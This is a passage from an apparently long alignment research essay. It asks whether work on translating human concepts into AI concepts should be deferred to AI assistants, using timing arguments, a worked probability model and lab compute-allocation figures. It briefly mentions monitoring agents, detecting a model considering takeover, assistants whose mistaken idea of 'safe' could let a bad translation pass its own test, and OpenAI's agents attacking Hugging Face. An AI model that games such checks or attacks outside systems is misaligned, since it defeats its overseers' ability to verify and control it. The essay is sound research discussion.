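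The sceptic wanted an example where the idea had helped. The author had once thought that detailed models of human irrationality, though hard to build, would let an AI system infer what people really want from their flawed choices. By thinking about ontologies, the author saw that this plan left out a step. The inferred wants would still be in human terms, and someone would have to translate them into the system's terms. Anyone who could do that translation might as well use it to ask the system what it knows, and skip the model of irrationality.

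The sceptic had a technical answer to this. Suppose people's behaviour is d(U), where U is what they value and d describes how they act on it, including their mistakes. Any translation between human and AI concepts can be treated as part of d, so a good enough model of irrationality already contains it. For example, if people approve of faked footage in the SmartVault, we could say either that they lack the system's knowledge or that they are biased in favour of footage with diamonds in it. Both descriptions fit their behaviour. The sceptic's point is correct, but including the translation in d doesn't make it any easier to find.

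The author's other defence was that several problems look alike once people see them as ontology identification. One is finding where a model represents human values, so that the model can pursue them. Another is noticing when a model is considering whether it could take over. A third is deciding whether someone has interpreted a neuron correctly, which is nearly the same question as what makes a translation correct. The sceptic found this reasonable, and thought a strong method for eliciting latent knowledge was probably more achievable than learning preferences from a full model of human thought.

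This is a fairly modest case for working on the problem directly. The author used the idea to reject one plan and connect several others, which saves effort but doesn't produce a translation.

### Checks and candidates

These lines of work differ in whether they supply ways to check a translation or translations to check.

| Work | Ways to check | Candidate translations |
|---|---|---|
| Natural latents | A test of whether a human concept must be recoverable from another agent's | None |
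| Condensation | Conditions under which two systems of concepts must match | Features, if researchers condense a network's activations |
| Causal abstraction | Swaps that separate rival meanings | Features, if researchers search for ones that pass |
| ARC's formal explanations | A possible alarm when the usual explanation fails | Few, since the explanations are for computers |
| Test beds | Known answers for scoring a method | None |
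| Probes and other elicitation methods | Some, when two methods disagree | Features and answers |

Assistants will probably be much better than people at producing candidates, because they can try thousands of features overnight and will have access to the actual system. By then, a probe that someone trains by hand this year may be useful only as practice.

Assistants could do some of the work on the checks, such as proving theorems about natural latents, running the swaps and generating new cases for a test bed. But if they also chose the conditions, the human model and the cases, a mistake in their idea of "safe" could appear in both the translation and the test, and the translation would pass. To avoid this, people need some checks developed without the assistants, though they don't have to build every check themselves. Even these checks can become less informative. Once a test bed is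 public, later assistants may be trained on it, and a good score will then mean less, so its builders should keep some of the cases private.

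## How should the dispute change what researchers work on now?

Much of the dispute about deferral is about timing. Most people on both sides expect AI systems to eventually do a lot of the work on ontology identification, so they have to decide which parts humans should do first. The philosopher Toby Ord discussed this kind of choice in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014).

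### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Ord's main reason to wait is *nearsightedness*. The further away a threat is, the less people know about its form and how to deal with it. Someone might spend a decade on one approach to safe AI and then learn that it addressed the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thinks specific research done early could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

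Something like this has already happened in automated interpretability. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote explanations for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, but researchers have since largely moved from neurons to features, so those explanations are of little use to someone trying to find how a newer model represents a diamond. The discovery that wrong explanations can score well on the usual metrics has remained more useful, because the same problem can affect explanations of features.

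When Ord wrote the essay, surveyed experts gave 2040 as their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI, so he was thinking about work done decades ahead. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. The company may miss that target, but nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait when the systems may be only a few years away. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan their whole portfolio of work with that uncertainty in mind.

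Some of his reasons to start early apply to ontology identification better than others. One reason is *course setting*, since a change of direction helps more the sooner it happens. If researchers learned now that contentment is far from being a natural latent, laboratories could avoid designs whose safety depends on translating that concept. Learning this after building such a system would help them much less.

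Another is *self-improvement*, which for Ord includes any lasting gain in skill that takes little upkeep. A person who has spent two years finding faults in proposed translations will judge an assistant's proposals better, whatever system the assistant is studying, and people can't acquire this skill in a week once the assistants are available.

Ord's argument from growth partly favours deferral. He suggests that an hour spent early on building a movement could produce a hundred hours of labour later, and an hour spent building a good assistant might produce far more. He concludes that direct research is usually better done later, and that people who do it early should do it for its effects on course setting, self-improvement and growth. This would justify early work on a test bed that attracts new researchers to the problem, but probably not on a hand-made map of one current model's concepts.

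### Research that has to happen in sequence

*Serial depth* is the reason for starting early that Ord is least sure of. Some work consists of stages that people must finish in order, like the floors of a skyscraper, and adding workers does little to speed it up. The business examples Ord knows of involve a couple of years at most.

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the sequence could be much longer in alignment. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years makes success impossible, even if doing so gets all 900 years of parallel research done.

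Soares argues that technical fields often develop around slightly wrong concepts. A new generation then learns enough from the old framework to see the problem clearly, and is young enough to replace the framework. This may have to happen several times.

His clearest example of parallel research is close to part of ontology identification. A very large group of people with good enough tools for looking inside an AI system could study its mind and work out what it was thinking. His clearest example of serial research is finding the right concepts for thinking about minds. Under this division, searching a network for candidate translations can wait for a large workforce of assistants, but working out what makes a translation correct should start now.

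The history of the problem fits this division but doesn't establish it. De Blanc proposed a standard for translations in 2011, ARC still lacked a general one ten years later, and the theorem on natural latents came out in 2025. Progress looks slow and sequential, but so few people worked on these questions that it is hard to tell whether a larger field would have moved faster.

Assistants might also shorten the sequence itself, since a system that thinks 50 times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in six months. But if five of those 25 years were experiments or human judgement that nobody could speed up, the same work would take 5.4 years (5 + 20/50). Serial depth is therefore a better reason to develop people's judgement early than to prove theorems early.

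Commenters on Soares's post raise other doubts. One points out that people may not know which serial work to do until they see the results of parallel work. For instance, trying many interpretability methods might reveal which theory is missing. Another describes an "alignment escape velocity", at which methods good enough for today's systems help people develop methods for the next systems before anyone builds them. This wouldn't require a complete theory, but laboratories would probably have to agree not to build systems they couldn't yet align.

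Soares aims his argument mainly at people who justify AI capabilities research by saying that it advances alignment even more than capabilities. The argument also applies to anyone building assistants for ontology identification, because an assistant good enough to help would probably speed up AI development too. That would leave less time for the work that has to be done in sequence, even though much more labour would be available for work that can be done in parallel.

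### A calculation with three cases

A rough calculation with illustrative numbers shows how these considerations combine. Success here means that people have a correct translation of the concepts they need before a mismatch does serious harm. There may be a long period, a short one or none in which assistants can help and people can check the assistants' work.

| Period of checkable help | Probability | Success without groundwork | Success with groundwork | Contribution to the gain |
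|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.5 | 80% | 85% | 2.5 points |
| Short | 0.3 | 20% | 40% | 6 points |
| Absent | 0.2 | 2% | 7% | 1 point |

Groundwork raises the overall chance of success by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4% to 55.9%. Six of those points come from the short period, although it has only a 30% chance of happening. Groundwork adds less if the period is long, because the assistants have time to recover from a poor start, or if there is no such period, because people still have to solve almost the whole problem alone.

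Because groundwork adds 5 points in both the long and the absent case, the total depends only on s, the probability of a short period:

gain = 5 + 15s

An optimist who gives the three cases probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 gets a gain of 7.25 percentage points, and so does a pessimist who gives them 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. But the pessimist starts from a much lower chance of success, so the gain nearly doubles it, from 8.6% to 15.9%.

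A defender of deferral would do better to dispute how much groundwork helps. If assistants could soon reproduce most of it, the gain might be 1 point in a long period and 10 in a short one. A critic such as Wentworth could reply that the 80% is too high for people who don't understand the problem, however long they have. The table shows the effect of these changes.

| View | Long | Short | Absent | Total gain |
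|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 0.5 × 5 | 0.3 × 20 | 0.2 × 5 | 9.5 points |
| Optimist who also expects assistants to redo most groundwork | 0.8 × 1 | 0.15 × 10 | 0.05 × 5 | 2.55 points |
| Critic who expects a short period | 0.2 × 5 | 0.5 × 20 | 0.3 × 5 | 12.5 points |
| Critic who puts success in a long period at 60% without groundwork and 80% with it | 0.5 × 20 | 0.3 × 20 | 0.2 × 5 | 17 points |

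Groundwork helps in every row, but only because the inputs include that benefit. A researcher has to compare it with other uses of the same year. One alternative is research on oversight, which could turn a short period into a long one. On the starting figures, success is 80% likely in a long period and 20% likely in a short one, so each percentage point of probability that moves from short to long adds 0.6 points to the chance of success. Oversight research would therefore have to move about 16 points of probability to match groundwork, or only about 4 for the optimist in the second row.

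People who disagree about how much groundwork AI assistants could redo can therefore reach opposite recommendations. Researchers could test how much current agents can redo by giving them an old groundwork problem whose solution they haven't seen and checking how much of that solution they reproduce.

### What to do with the next year

Wentworth would have people study the hardest parts of alignment now so that they can judge AI work on them later. For ontology identification, that might mean spending a year trying to say what makes a translation correct. Even a researcher who failed would be more likely to notice when an AI assistant had assumed the answer without saying so. But this expertise is hard to check, because someone could work on the problem for years, become very confident and still be wrong.

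Carlsmith proposes first automating the work that people can evaluate. Under this proposal, assistants would do the searches for features, the swaps between cases and the proofs. Chen and colleagues have shown that agents can already reduce faults that a benchmark measures. Automating this work early might make assistants useful sooner, and so turn an absent period into a short one. On the starting figures, moving 10 points of probability from absent to short raises the chance of success by 3.3 points with groundwork, but by only 1.8 without it.

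Agents are more ready for some of this work than for the rest. OpenAI estimates that its coding agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), they succeed at only 29% of tasks that involve building environments to train and evaluate models. Test beds for concept translation are such environments, so people should probably keep building them for now.

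Research on oversight is useful for many problems. Ord thinks such general resources suffer least from nearsightedness, because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. In the calculation, moving 10 points from the short to the long case adds 6 points without groundwork but 4.5 with it, so the shift and the groundwork partly substitute for each other. Better debates or critics would still do little for a translation that fails only where no judge knows the truth.

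Some researchers who expect to automate alignment also want people to do object-level research now, perhaps mainly so that they can automate it well. They reason that if today's researchers could solve the problem with much more time, they could probably also solve it with many AI systems of about human ability. The experience would also help in small ways. For example, someone who had spent months trying to read black and white discs from the Othello network would know to ask an assistant for other ways of describing the board. However, later research may need different skills, and today's best researchers may be poor judges of it.

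This last view removes much of the conflict between Wentworth's advice and Carlsmith's. The same person can work on what makes a translation correct, write down how to test each attempt, and hand the tests to an agent as soon as it can run them. None of these approaches gives much reason to map a current model's concepts by hand just to have the map, though a beginner might learn a lot by doing it.

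### Will the AI labour go to alignment?

All of this assumes that companies will use their assistants for alignment research. One critic points out that AI companies assign only a small share of their many human workers to alignment, and asks why it doesn't deserve most of them now if it will deserve most of the AI workers later. The leading company will probably still have a rival a few months behind it, and can give the same reason for hurrying that it gives today.

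Companies could answer that their priorities will change, because present systems are far less dangerous than the ones that would do this research. A small share of a company's labour might also be enough, because the same 5% would achieve more as its AI systems improved. That depends on whether the assistants get better at alignment faster than it gets more difficult.

Doubt about whether companies will provide the labour changes the calculation a great deal. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they don't, and that people are then no better off than if the period were absent. The overall chance of success without groundwork falls from 46.4% to 24.2%, but the gain from groundwork falls only from 9.5 points to 7.25. Oversight research loses half its value, because a longer period doesn't help if nobody uses it. To match groundwork, it would now have to move about 24 points of probability from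 a short period to a long one, up from 16.

In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of Anthropic's research computing, but its share was 12% for research carried out by AI, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, so the true safety shares may be higher. The 12% is mildly encouraging for deferral, since it suggests that safety gets a larger share of AI labour than of the total. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any time in August. If they divided their time in the same proportion, about 3,600 would be doing safety work.

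People at OpenAI have moved towards safety work. *Research acceleration*, a company update from November 2026, says that documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with faster growth after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. According to iXBT, the company's safety researchers nevertheless credited people with all the main ideas behind their recent work and said models had helped carry them out. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, describes another large use of resources for safety, but that compute is used to monitor agents, not for alignment research.

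Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that it doesn't yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely. The main new commitments concern outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to what its internal risk assessment teams have. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI names four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Goodfire, will study the internals of models during training, which may be relevant to ontology identification. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. None of these commitments sets a minimum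 share of AI labour for alignment.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of computing power for safety research that outsiders can inspect. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on reduces a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. These results depend heavily on assumptions about how well safety research works.

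Gan also finds that little is lost by committing to such a share before anyone knows how productive the research will be, unless that research also makes AI more capable. Automated alignment research may well do that, as Soares fears, so a commitment would have to specify what counts as safety.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies publish audited accounts of their computing, perhaps every two weeks, and count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also helps safety. Each report would describe a random sample of the other projects, for example 30. This would help show whether anyone was working on concept translation, since a company could meet a minimum share for these projects entirely with research on jailbreaks. If translation took up 3% of the computing power used for these projects, a single sample of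 30 would miss it about 40% of the time (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40), but six independent samples would all miss it less than 1% of the time.
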